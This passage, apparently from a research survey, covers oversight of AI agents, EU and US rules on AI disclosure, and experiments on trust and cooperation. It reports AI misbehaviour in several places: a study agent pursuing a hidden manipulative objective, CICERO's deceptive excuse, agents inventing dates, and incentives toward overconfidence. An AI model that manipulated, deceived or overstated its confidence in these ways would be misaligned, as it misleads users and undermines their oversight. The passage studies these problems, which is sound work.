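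Letting people intervene at each step helped when the error became visible as the agent worked. In the Japan trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene at each step succeeded in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not. Being able to intervene made no significant difference to success on the other tasks.

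Success ranged from 47% with plan editing alone to 56% with both kinds of involvement, and the differences between the four groups were not significant. Planning increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and following the steps increased effort. The researchers paid the group that did both for ten extra minutes. Newer agents can perform several actions in one step, so the currency error is dated. The general problem remains, because a plan shows what the agent intends and many errors arise only when it acts.

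### Warnings about manipulation

Designers can warn users that an agent may be working against them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI that followed a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these participants could open a tag to see the phrase, the tactic and the possible motive.

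On a 100-point belief scale, the agent moved unwarned participants 15.3 points towards its objective and warned participants 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. Average trust in its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5. Warned participants also rated the agent as less reliable and its advice as more biased, but most of them didn't confront it and questioned its motives in fewer than one message in twenty.

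This agent deserved less trust, so the fall in trust was appropriate. But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so we can't tell whether the warnings improved people's judgement or would have made them equally suspicious of an honest agent, and so rely on it too little. A further group with an honest agent and occasional false warnings would have settled this.

The warnings were also unrealistically accurate. Before writing each reply, the agent recorded the tactic it planned to use, and the interface based its warnings on that record. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

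Even a far better detector could give mostly false warnings if manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will produce about 59 warnings, of which 50 are false. Parasuraman and Riley observed that people stop heeding alarms of any kind when most of them are false.

### Which designs reduce both errors?

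| Design | People and task | Accepting what is wrong | Rejecting what is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained suggestions (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199, meals | Followed 64% of wrong suggestions | Not reported |
| Cognitive forcing (same experiment) | 199, meals | Fell to 48% | Not reported; may have risen slightly |
| Calibrated confidence (Li and colleagues) | 252, city photos | Lower than with an overconfident AI | Lower than with an underconfident AI |
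| Telling users that the AI is overconfident (same experiment) | 252, city photos | No clear difference from a calibrated AI | Higher than with a calibrated AI |
| Labels that match correctness (Fregosi and colleagues) | 184, puzzles | Lower | Lower |
| Plan editing (*Plan-Then-Execute*) | 248, errands | Still trusted most flawed plans | Made correct plans worse |
| Step-by-step involvement (same experiment) | 248, errands | Caught errors in one task of six | No clear change |
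| Reliability profile (Rabanser and colleagues) | No users | Not tested | Not tested |
| Manipulation warnings (Smith and colleagues) | 488, personal advice | Belief change fell by 78% | Not tested |

Accurate confidence is the only design here with evidence that it reduces both errors. It depends more on the model than on the interface. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence had moved closer to their accuracy. But on the open-ended assistant tasks, the models had not improved at giving lower confidence to their failures than to their successes, and some of the newest had become worse.

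### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

All these designs assume that the user's problem is deciding how far to trust the AI. Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as an aim for well-defined problems but object to it as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is right about the distance. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust was perfectly calibrated, but she was relying on the AI to answer the wrong question. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

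Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: choosing among options, choosing a way of deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Delegating to an AI is one way of deciding, as are following a rule, taking small steps and keeping to a routine. Experiments on trust usually fix the second and third levels and test only whether the participant accepts the recommendation. At the engineering firm, such an experiment could show that the employee was right to trust the agent's choice of flight, but not that a phone call to the client would have made the trip unnecessary. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI systems help people uncover and discuss these uncertainties.

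Benk and Sokol also argue that better mathematics alone will not fix trust calibration. Guo and colleagues define appropriate reliance with statistical decision theory, comparing a person's choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This requires known values for each outcome, which Benk and Sokol say people facing open-ended problems often don't have.

There is still a good case for aiming for calibrated trust, both for plain errors such as a ticket for the wrong day and for cases where an agent helps with the higher levels. An employee who asks an agent whether she needs to travel at all has to judge whether it has left out an option or misunderstood what the client wants. She may need calibrated trust even more here, because a missing option is harder to notice than a wrong date.

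Another practical advantage of calibrated trust is that experiments can show when a design fails to produce it, as the plan-editing results do. Benk and Sokol offer no comparable test for their alternative, and they admit that it is hard to judge a decision by its process when the outcome is bad. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it. Their argument shows that calibrated trust can't be the whole aim, but it gives designers little reason to stop aiming for it in the bookings, payments and status reports that make up much of an agent's work.

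### Slower and less popular

Designs that make people check the AI's work take time and effort, and users don't always like them. In the meal experiment, people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues warn that systems with cognitive forcing may attract fewer users for this reason.

Users may even reward an agent more for sounding certain than for labelling its confidence correctly. In the puzzle experiment, participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. Advice given with high confidence averaged 2.48 and advice given with low confidence 1.87. The difference between matching and reversed labels was far smaller (2.21 against 2.09). A provider that tuned its agent to such ratings would end up making it sound certain. Fregosi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which exaggerating an AI's confidence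 sometimes improved people's decisions, which gives providers a reasonable argument for exaggerating. But the exaggeration works by giving users a false belief about the AI, and Li and colleagues point out that the same technique could steer people into choices that harm them.

None of these experiments observed customers choosing between products, so the commercial pressure is an inference from ratings. Some buyers may well pay for caution. The engineering firm has to compensate its client for a delivery date the agent invented, so it has more reason to want a slow check than the employee who must wait through it sixty times a day. The client, who would benefit most from the check, has no say in which product the firm buys.

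The conflict is weakest for designs that don't use the employee's time. Testing an agent repeatedly before deployment costs the deployer money for computing but doesn't interrupt her. If the agent's confidence were better calibrated, she could check fewer bookings and still find more of the errors. However, the provider would have to sell an agent that reports uncertainty more often.

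## When must an agent say that it is an AI and whom it acts for?

An agent's user knows that she is dealing with an AI, but the people the agent writes to may not. If the employee's agent signs its emails with her name, the client in Lyon will assume that she wrote them. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. Under official guidelines, an agent should also name the person it acts for. State laws in the US mostly require less.

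### Why disclose, and why not always

One argument for disclosure rests on consent. Suppose the client replies that his company is short of cash and asks for more time to pay. He thinks he is confiding in a person he has met and believes to be discreet. If an agent reads and files the message, he has shared the news with a system he never agreed to deal with. He might also have put less effort into the reply if he had known that nobody at the firm would read it.

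People also need to know what they are relying on. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the guidelines, lists the purposes of disclosure, which include avoiding over-reliance and helping people calibrate their trust. Labelling the agent as AI achieves only part of this. The client no longer has reason to think that an engineer considered the delivery date before promising it, but he still doesn't know how often this agent gets such dates right.

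Disclosure should also make impersonation harder. CICERO's excuse that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend would not have fooled a player who knew it was an AI. However, Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, points out that fraudsters are the least likely to label anything. It adds that labels could make unlabelled messages more believable, an effect similar to one found in research on misinformation warnings.

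A duty to disclose every use of AI would go too far. An engineer with dyslexia who has an AI correct her emails would have to reveal that she needs help, even though she decides what to write and checks the result. Readers would also stop noticing the labels if nearly every message carried one.

Naming the person behind an agent can do harm too. A woman leaving a violent partner may want an agent to ask about flats without giving her name. In common-law countries, human agents can often make a contract without revealing that they act for someone else.

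A company could also use an AI label to excuse its agent's false statements. If the agent gave a client a false delivery date, the company could reply that he knew he was dealing with an AI. Green raised a similar objection to human oversight, arguing that an overseer who can't do the job still makes a system look safe.

These objections, except the worry about anonymity, are much weaker when the AI itself conducts the exchange and the other person would otherwise think it was human. Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers roughly that situation.

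### Who must give notice, and when

Article 50(1), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. It places no duty on deployers or users. For the engineering firm's agent, the duty falls on the company that developed it. The firm would take on the duty only if it built its own agent, or modified someone else's and put it into service under its own name. A provider outside the EU must generally comply if people use its system's output in the EU. The provider still has this duty when a private person sends an agent to book a holiday, because the Act's exemption for personal use covers only deployers.

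This division of duties is weak because Article 50(1) places no duty on the firm, which decides how its agent signs emails and could tell it to pose as the employee. To address this, the guidelines make the provider responsible for effective notice throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. Providers therefore have good reason to build a notice that deployers can't easily switch off. A deployer that misleads consumers may also break EU consumer law, which applies alongside the AI Act.

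The guidelines describe direct interaction as a two-way exchange between a person and an AI, usually in real time or close to it. Email counts, a single exchange is enough, and the AI may write first. A traditional out-of-office reply doesn't count because it isn't AI, and a spam filter doesn't count because it doesn't converse with anyone. A message that a person writes with AI help and then sends doesn't count either. But a provider can't avoid the duty merely because a human could have stepped in.

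Each person must receive the notice by their first interaction with the system, in a form that is clear and easy to distinguish from everything around it. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is enough in most cases. The guidelines call for reminders where the risk is greater, for example in financial advice, complaints handling and conversations with children, or where people need to stay in control of an agent's actions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

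An agent does not have to say that it is an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, a test that draws on EU consumer law. The provider has to consider who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target market, and what an average person in that audience would notice. The guidelines limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough under the guidelines, because people may still fail to recognise one.

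A separate exception covers AI that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. It could cover an AI agent that police use undercover, but not a chatbot that lets the public report crimes.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

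The maximum fine for breaching this duty is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. Systems already on the market had no grace period, but by the start of December 2026 the duty had applied for only four months.

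### What the guidelines expect of agents

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved the content of its draft guidelines on transparency obligations for AI systems. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations. Jones Walker dates their publication in the EU's Official Journal to 12 November, under the number C/2026/6005.

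Paragraph 31 of the July text covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. Under the text, such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and identify "the person on whose behalf" it acts. Jones Walker quotes the same requirement from the version in the Official Journal. The European Commission says this disclosure is needed to show where a message comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

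A provider often can't know in advance whom its agent will contact. An address such as "reservations@" might reach a receptionist or a booking program. Under the guidelines, a provider that can't reliably tell should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. This includes a person who represents a company, so the duty also covers email between businesses.

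The agent should also disclose itself to its own user in every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. Taken literally, this could add to the notices that users already ignore. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", and it treats an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI as an obvious case. The employee hardly needs to be told again that her agent is an AI. But the guidelines give the same advice for when an agent relies on the output of another AI instead of a person, and she might not know that a hotel's AI had confirmed her booking unless the agent told her.

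The guidelines are non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU. But Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

The Commission's advice to name the person behind the agent is the most open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI and does not mention anyone the AI acts for. If an authority fined a provider whose agent had disclosed that it was an AI but not whom it acted for, the provider could argue that the guidelines impose a duty that is not in the Article. The authority could reply that people can't properly understand what they are dealing with unless they know whom it acts for. The provider's argument seems to fit the wording better, though the advice makes practical sense.

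Jones Walker considers it more important to know who is bound by what a negotiating partner agrees to than to know that the partner is software. The hotel in Lyon, for example, mainly cares who will pay for the room. The guidelines don't specify whether "the person" should be the employee who gave the instruction or the firm that pays. An agent could easily name both, and the firm's name would be more useful in a dispute. A name in an email proves nothing by itself, but the guidelines mention digital credentials that could be used to verify an agent's identity.

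### Four cases

A support chatbot on a shop's website clearly needs a notice that it is an AI. The European Commission gives helpdesk chatbots as an example of systems whose replies people may mistake for a human's. An opening message such as "You are interacting with an AI system" would satisfy the rule. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" would not, nor would a line in the terms and conditions or a general statement that the website uses AI. If AI and staff share a conversation, the notice must cover the AI's replies, except those a person has properly reviewed and sent. The shop's name on the page will usually show whom the chatbot acts for.

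When the employee's agent emails a hotel to ask for a late check-in, a receptionist will probably read the message, and the agent can respond to her answer. This exchange counts as direct interaction, even if it is the only one. The guidelines suggest an AI label at the top of an agent's email, and here the label could also say that the agent is writing for the employee and her firm. A watermark that only software can read would not be enough. If the agent later phones the hotel and a different receptionist answers, that receptionist also needs a notice at the start of the call.

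Article 50(1) does not apply when the employee asks an AI for a draft, reviews it and sends it herself. The client is then corresponding with her, and she answers for the email. This is a sensible place to draw the line, though it relies on her review. The guidelines require human senders to have "properly reviewed" the AI's output and to be the main people in the conversation, but they don't define a proper review of an email.

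If the employee approves sixty messages a day without reading them, the agent is in effect writing to the client directly. The provider can hardly distinguish this from careful review, since it sees only a click in both cases. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that a click may be weak evidence of review. A cautious provider might label every email its agent composes and sends, and drop the label only when the user opens the draft in her own mail program and sends it from there.

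If the firm's agent negotiates a room rate with the hotel's agent and no person takes part, neither agent has to disclose itself to the other, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. Once a hotel manager joins the conversation, the firm's agent has to identify itself to him. When it reports the agreed rate to the employee, it should also tell her if it relied on information from another AI. The exemption works only if the agents can tell whether they are dealing with a person. A hotel's agent that writes like a person could mislead the firm's agent and, through that agent's report, the employee. An agent that isn't sure should therefore disclose itself.

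### Marks and labels on content

Other parts of Article 50 regulate content, and an agent can fall under several at once. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it, with exceptions such as standard editing. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and could pass for authentic. Deployers must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines define review for this exception, and a spelling check or cursory approval does not count.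 The duty to label text would not apply to a private email to a client, because the email isn't published.

### State laws in the US

In the United States, disclosure laws vary by state, and the best-known ones apply to much narrower situations than Article 50(1). California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. But it applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot removes the liability. A company does not break this law if its customers merely assume that a chatbot is human. The law probably does not cover private email either, since it defines "online" by reference to public-facing websites and applications.

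California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must give notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity, so it doesn't cover most agents used at work.

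Utah passed its rule in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. A business using generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only if the consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. People in licensed occupations, such as medicine, must disclose it even if nobody asks, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect sensitive data and give advice on important decisions. Maine's 2025 law is closer to the EU's. Anyone using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer must clearly tell the consumer that they are not dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were.

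| Law, as enacted | When notice is due | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots | To avoid liability for intentional deception about a sale or vote | Bots used without intent to deceive |
| California, companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Bots used only for customer service or other business purposes |
| Utah | If a consumer asks, or in high-risk licensed services | Most consumers who don't ask |
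| Maine | If a reasonable consumer might be misled | Dealings between businesses |

Utah's consumer protection agency can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. In Maine, a violation counts as an unfair trade practice. California's companion-chatbot law lets people who suffer an injury sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A shop's support chatbot would need a notice in Maine if customers might take it for a person, but in Utah it would usually have to say it is an AI only if someone asked. None of the four laws would normally require the employee's agent to identify itself to a hotel, and none requires an agent to name the person it acts for. The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers from sellers who use AI, but when an agent books a room, the AI works for the buyer and the person it might mislead is the seller's receptionist.

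## What happens to trust and cooperation when AI involvement is disclosed?

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act give better-calibrated trust as one purpose of disclosure. Researchers have mostly tested the simpler question of whether people trust or cooperate less once they know that AI is involved. They often do, but the effect depends on whether a person has admitted to using AI or the other party is itself an AI.

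If an employee tells a client in Lyon that an AI drafted her email to him, he is still dealing with her, though he may think less of her for using it. EU law usually lets her choose whether to tell him. If her AI agent writes to him directly, he has to decide how to treat a machine.

### People who admit to using AI

In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, compared trust in people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI with trust in those that did not. Disclosure lowered trust every time. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports more than 5,000 participants in total and gives some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These percentages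 are drops in trust ratings, not the share of people who would take their business elsewhere.

Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article by the two researchers, reports that participants' own frequent use of AI made no difference to the drop.

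Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use. The researchers therefore suggest that people who use AI may do better to disclose it themselves, even though this also lowers trust.

They attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as less proper for the setting. Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) examines this explanation more closely. In one experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the others saw a loading wheel with no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without it (p = 0.03). Both groups read the same letter, so worse writing can't explain the difference.

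Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also found his way of working less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that an unusual practice attracts scrutiny, which raises doubts about effort and sincerity, and that these doubts reduce trust. The data fit this account, but the researchers randomised only the disclosure, so the order of the steps comes from their statistical model. People expect personal attention in a dismissal letter but may care much less about who drafted a note confirming a meeting.

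Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar effect, an "AI penalty", in a preregistered experiment with 547 people. It applied both to messages that AI had written and to messages it had helped to write. However, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts in which disclosure increased trustworthiness. Without disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from.

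These results may differ because readers of research abstracts regard AI editing as normal. They could also differ because disclosure disappoints readers who assumed a person did the work and reassures those who already suspected AI, but Schilke and Reimann found a penalty whether or not people already knew about the AI.

### How much detail to give

If a bare admission makes people suspicious, a fuller account of what the AI did might reassure them. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* with 40 people, who each read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles had no disclosure. The other eight had either a one-line notice or a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, stated that human editors had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers excluded six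 people who had missed or skipped a notice despite instructions to read it.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Readers willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice lowered trust significantly only for lifestyle articles. The overall fall in subscriptions just missed statistical significance, but was clearer when the detailed notice said that AI had written most of the article. Yet 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed notice. They valued knowing what the AI had done, even though this seems to have made them less willing to subscribe.

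The increase in checking gives some support to the Commission's view, because readers who check sources can find out whether an article deserves their trust. But participants mentioned interest in the topic slightly more often than trust as a reason for checking. All participants read the articles without disclosure first, so some of the increase may have come from growing used to the task. The researchers did not vary the articles' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the notices led people to check the articles that most needed it.

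### Partners who are AI

People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial than with a human, a pattern researchers call the "machine penalty". Many experiments on this pattern use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more if both cooperate than if both defect, but earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates.

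*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played this game repeatedly with either a human or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others, to separate the effect of how the bot played from the effect of knowing it was a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

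People can cooperate less with an AI without trusting it less. Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Better-calibrated trust would not prevent this kind of loss of cooperation, because people feel less obliged to cooperate with the AI even when they expect it to cooperate with them.

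#### One exchange of messages

Conversation may help. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

With these payoffs, even a selfish player can do better by cooperating. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for the rest of the game, a player who defects gains 7 points now but loses 13 points in every later round, an expected loss of 52 points over the average of four remaining rounds. But if the player expects the partner to defect anyway, defecting is the better choice. A conversation can help by convincing each side that the other will cooperate.

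Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2. Those who couldn't talk to it cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, but this gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

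People who could chat with their partner cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. The experiment can't show that chat removed a machine penalty, because no pairs of humans played without it. It also didn't test disclosure, because everyone with an AI partner knew it was an AI.

The AI was also unusually cooperative. It nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people cooperated with the AI unconditionally, compared with 15% of those playing a human. Unconditional cooperation was safe with this AI, but people would lose out if an agent exploited it.

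#### Behaviour and labels in groups

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no clear drop in cooperation when a group member was labelled as AI. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as either human or AI. In each round, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the contributor.

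People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had given in the previous round. In a test they had not preregistered, the researchers estimated that the AI label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens.

People's contributions depended on how the group behaved. Like the label, the bot's strategy made little difference to what people contributed, whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't reward a generous bot or punish a selfish one. A label may have more influence when people can see what the AI does and choose how to treat it.

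In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed data from 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision and did not know their own label. Players labelled "AI" received lower offers, which therefore can't have been a response to how real AI systems bargain.

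In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, but most of the earnings gap came from the smaller shares that AI-labelled players received when they were included. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offer was 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI.

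Telling players that the AI acted for a human did not clearly reduce the earnings gap. The gap was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent, though the researchers couldn't rule out a modest benefit. Under the Commission's guidelines, the employee's agent should name the person it acts for, but these results suggest that she could still get worse terms than if she had bargained herself. However, the game had no reputations or continuing business relationships, and a hotel might treat an agent better if it acted for a regular customer.

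### Why lower trust is not better calibration

An experiment that measures only trust can't show whether calibration has improved, because it doesn't compare trust with reliability. Suppose the client receives delivery dates from two agents, one that gets 90% of its dates right and one that gets 50% right. He believes engineers set the dates and expects 80% of them to hold. When he learns that AI set them, he lowers his estimate to 65% for both agents.

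The user's trust has fallen by 15 points, but on average it is as inaccurate as before. It was 10 points too low for the good agent and 30 too high for the poor one, and now it is 25 too low and 15 too high. He still can't tell the agents apart, so the resolution of his trust, in Lee and See's sense, hasn't improved. If both agents were right only half the time, the same fall would make his trust more accurate.

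To test calibration, researchers would have to vary the AI's quality as well as the label. They could show people advice from a good AI and a poor one, with and without a label, and measure expectations and reliance in all four conditions. The label helps if expectations move closer to actual accuracy, or if people become better at rejecting wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones.

| Experiment | What the label changed | Why it can't show better calibration |
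|---|---|---|
| Dismissal letter (Schilke and Reimann) | Lower trust in the sender | Everyone read the same letter |
| News notices (Prajod and colleagues) | More source checking, some loss of trust | Accuracy did not vary by design |
| Public goods game (Mutzner and colleagues) | Nothing detectable | Players couldn't see the bot's own contributions |
| Group bargaining (Godazgar and colleagues) | Lower earnings for "AI" players | People made all the decisions |

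An experiment by Altay and Gilardi varied both the labels on news headlines and whether the headlines were true. Prajod and colleagues report that the label "AI-generated" lowered perceived accuracy regardless of whether the headline was true and whether a human or an AI had written it. This looks like general suspicion rather than trust calibrated to accuracy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that people preferred AI-written answers until they learned that AI had written them.

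Distrust can also spread to systems whose behavior did not warrant it. Smith and colleagues found that warnings about manipulation lowered trust in an agent where lower trust was justified, but participants also trusted AI in general less after the experiment, whether or not they had seen the warnings.

When people lose trust in someone for using AI, it is harder to judge whether they are right. A student who learns that her professor grades with AI may reasonably conclude that he spent less time on her essay, and she is wrong only if he read it as carefully as before. To test whether such reactions are accurate, researchers would have to vary both how much care people took and whether they disclosed using AI.

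### The case for disclosing anyway

Disclosing AI involvement can reduce trust in the person who discloses it and make a useful agent less effective. Silence avoids both effects unless someone finds out. Suppose a person loses *a* units of trust by disclosing and *e* units by being found out, and the chance of being found out is *q*. If they care only about being trusted, they do better to stay silent whenever *q* is less than *a*/*e*. For example, if being found out loses them twice as much trust as disclosing, they do better to stay silent as long as the chance of being found out is below one half.

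The chance of being found out may often be low. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites evidence that readers increasingly struggle to recognise AI-written text, even if they know a lot about language models. The finding that being found out damages trust more than admitting AI use is therefore a weaker argument for honesty than it first appears.

A stronger argument is that concealment takes away the other person's choice, such as the client's choice to ask for an engineer instead. The same objection applies to bots that pose as humans to win more cooperation, even if everyone earns more as a result.

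When some writers hide their use of AI, those who don't use it may also lose readers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people who think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work penalise the writing they believe is AI-generated. In an online bookshop, readers can suspect any title, including one written without AI.

### Reducing the cost of honesty

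*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), another article by Schilke and Reimann at the University of Arizona, considers three policies for organisations, including voluntary and mandatory disclosure. If disclosure is voluntary, a designer who admits to using AI may lose work to a rival who keeps quiet. Mandatory disclosure could remove the rival's advantage if the organisation enforces it, and the researchers suggest using AI detectors to do so. A detector could wrongly flag human work, so an organisation would need other evidence before acting on the result.

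The third policy is to make AI use normal and accepted at work. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to weaken as AI use becomes routine, because disclosure will no longer seem unusual enough to invite scrutiny. This would help honest users, but it wouldn't necessarily improve calibration. People who now reject good work because of the label could rely too much on bad AI work once they stop reacting to it.

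Better disclosure notices could help. Fifteen participants in the news experiment suggested a short notice with more detail available on request. Prajod and colleagues also cite a study in which listing the sources behind an AI-generated article reduced the loss of trust. Sources are more useful than a general assurance because readers can check them.

The prisoner's dilemma results suggest giving people a chance to agree with an AI partner on what each side will do. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards and punishments also reduced the bias against partners people assumed were machines. An agent negotiating with a hotel could state its terms clearly and give the manager a way to complain to the firm if it broke them.

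The employee's agent could also tell the client whether an engineer had approved the delivery date. Unlike the words "written by AI", this would give the client a reason to trust an approved date more than an unapproved one. It would work only if the agent reported the approval accurately, so the firm would do better to take the approval status from its own records than from the agent's account.

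## Who is morally responsible for what an agent does?

If an agent tells the client in Lyon whom it acts for, he knows where to complain about a delivery date the firm can't meet, but not who, if anyone, deserves the blame. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, while a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it lacks knowledge.

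Both conditions weaken when several parties shape what an agent does. The provider trained the agent and designed its screens, so it has a lot of control over the agent's general behavior, but it never sees the client's email and can't know what the firm can deliver. The firm, as deployer, decided that the agent could write to clients. It knows its own capacity but may not know how often the agent invents dates. The employee can stop the message if the agent asks her first, and she may know the engineers' schedule, but she may see only a one-line summary of the message.

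### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody meets the conditions for blame. In his account, the manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns in use can depart from anything the manual could specify. His argument runs roughly as follows:

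1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their behaviour as they learn in use, and they can't learn without making mistakes.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control what such a machine does in a particular case.
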